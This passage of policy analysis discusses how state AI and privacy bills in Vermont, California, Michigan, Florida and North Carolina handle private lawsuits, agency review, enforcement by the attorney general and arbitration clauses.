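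Agency review could restrain repetitive private suits. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) describes a Vermont privacy bill that would require consumers to notify the attorney general and send the company a demand letter before suing. The bill would also exempt companies with less than $25 million in revenue. The same exemption in the ADA would have prevented about 64% of last year's website suits and removed most of the pressure on small sites to improve.

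If an official spent two hours on each of the 8,846 notices that California received under its labour law in a year, review would take about ten full-time staff. The review also has to cover settlements that the two sides reach before anyone sues, which California doesn't check. Legislators could make such a settlement unenforceable until the parties file it with the agency.

A Michigan bill that Ryan and colleagues describe avoids some of this by dividing enforcement between children and the AG. Children could sue only over actual harm from a chatbot, while the AG could seek penalties even if no one had been hurt. A Florida bill would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation and reserve punitive damages for the state. Both bills would leave violations without a victim to public officials, so enforcement in those cases would depend on how many officials there are.

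Even where a law lets users sue, many consumer apps have terms of service that require private arbitration, which can keep a case out of court and prevent users from suing as a group. Ryan and colleagues mention a North Carolina bill on rent-fixing software that would void such agreements, but federal arbitration law overrides most state attempts to void them. The terms are less likely to block whistleblower suits brought on the state's behalf, because the state never agreed to them.
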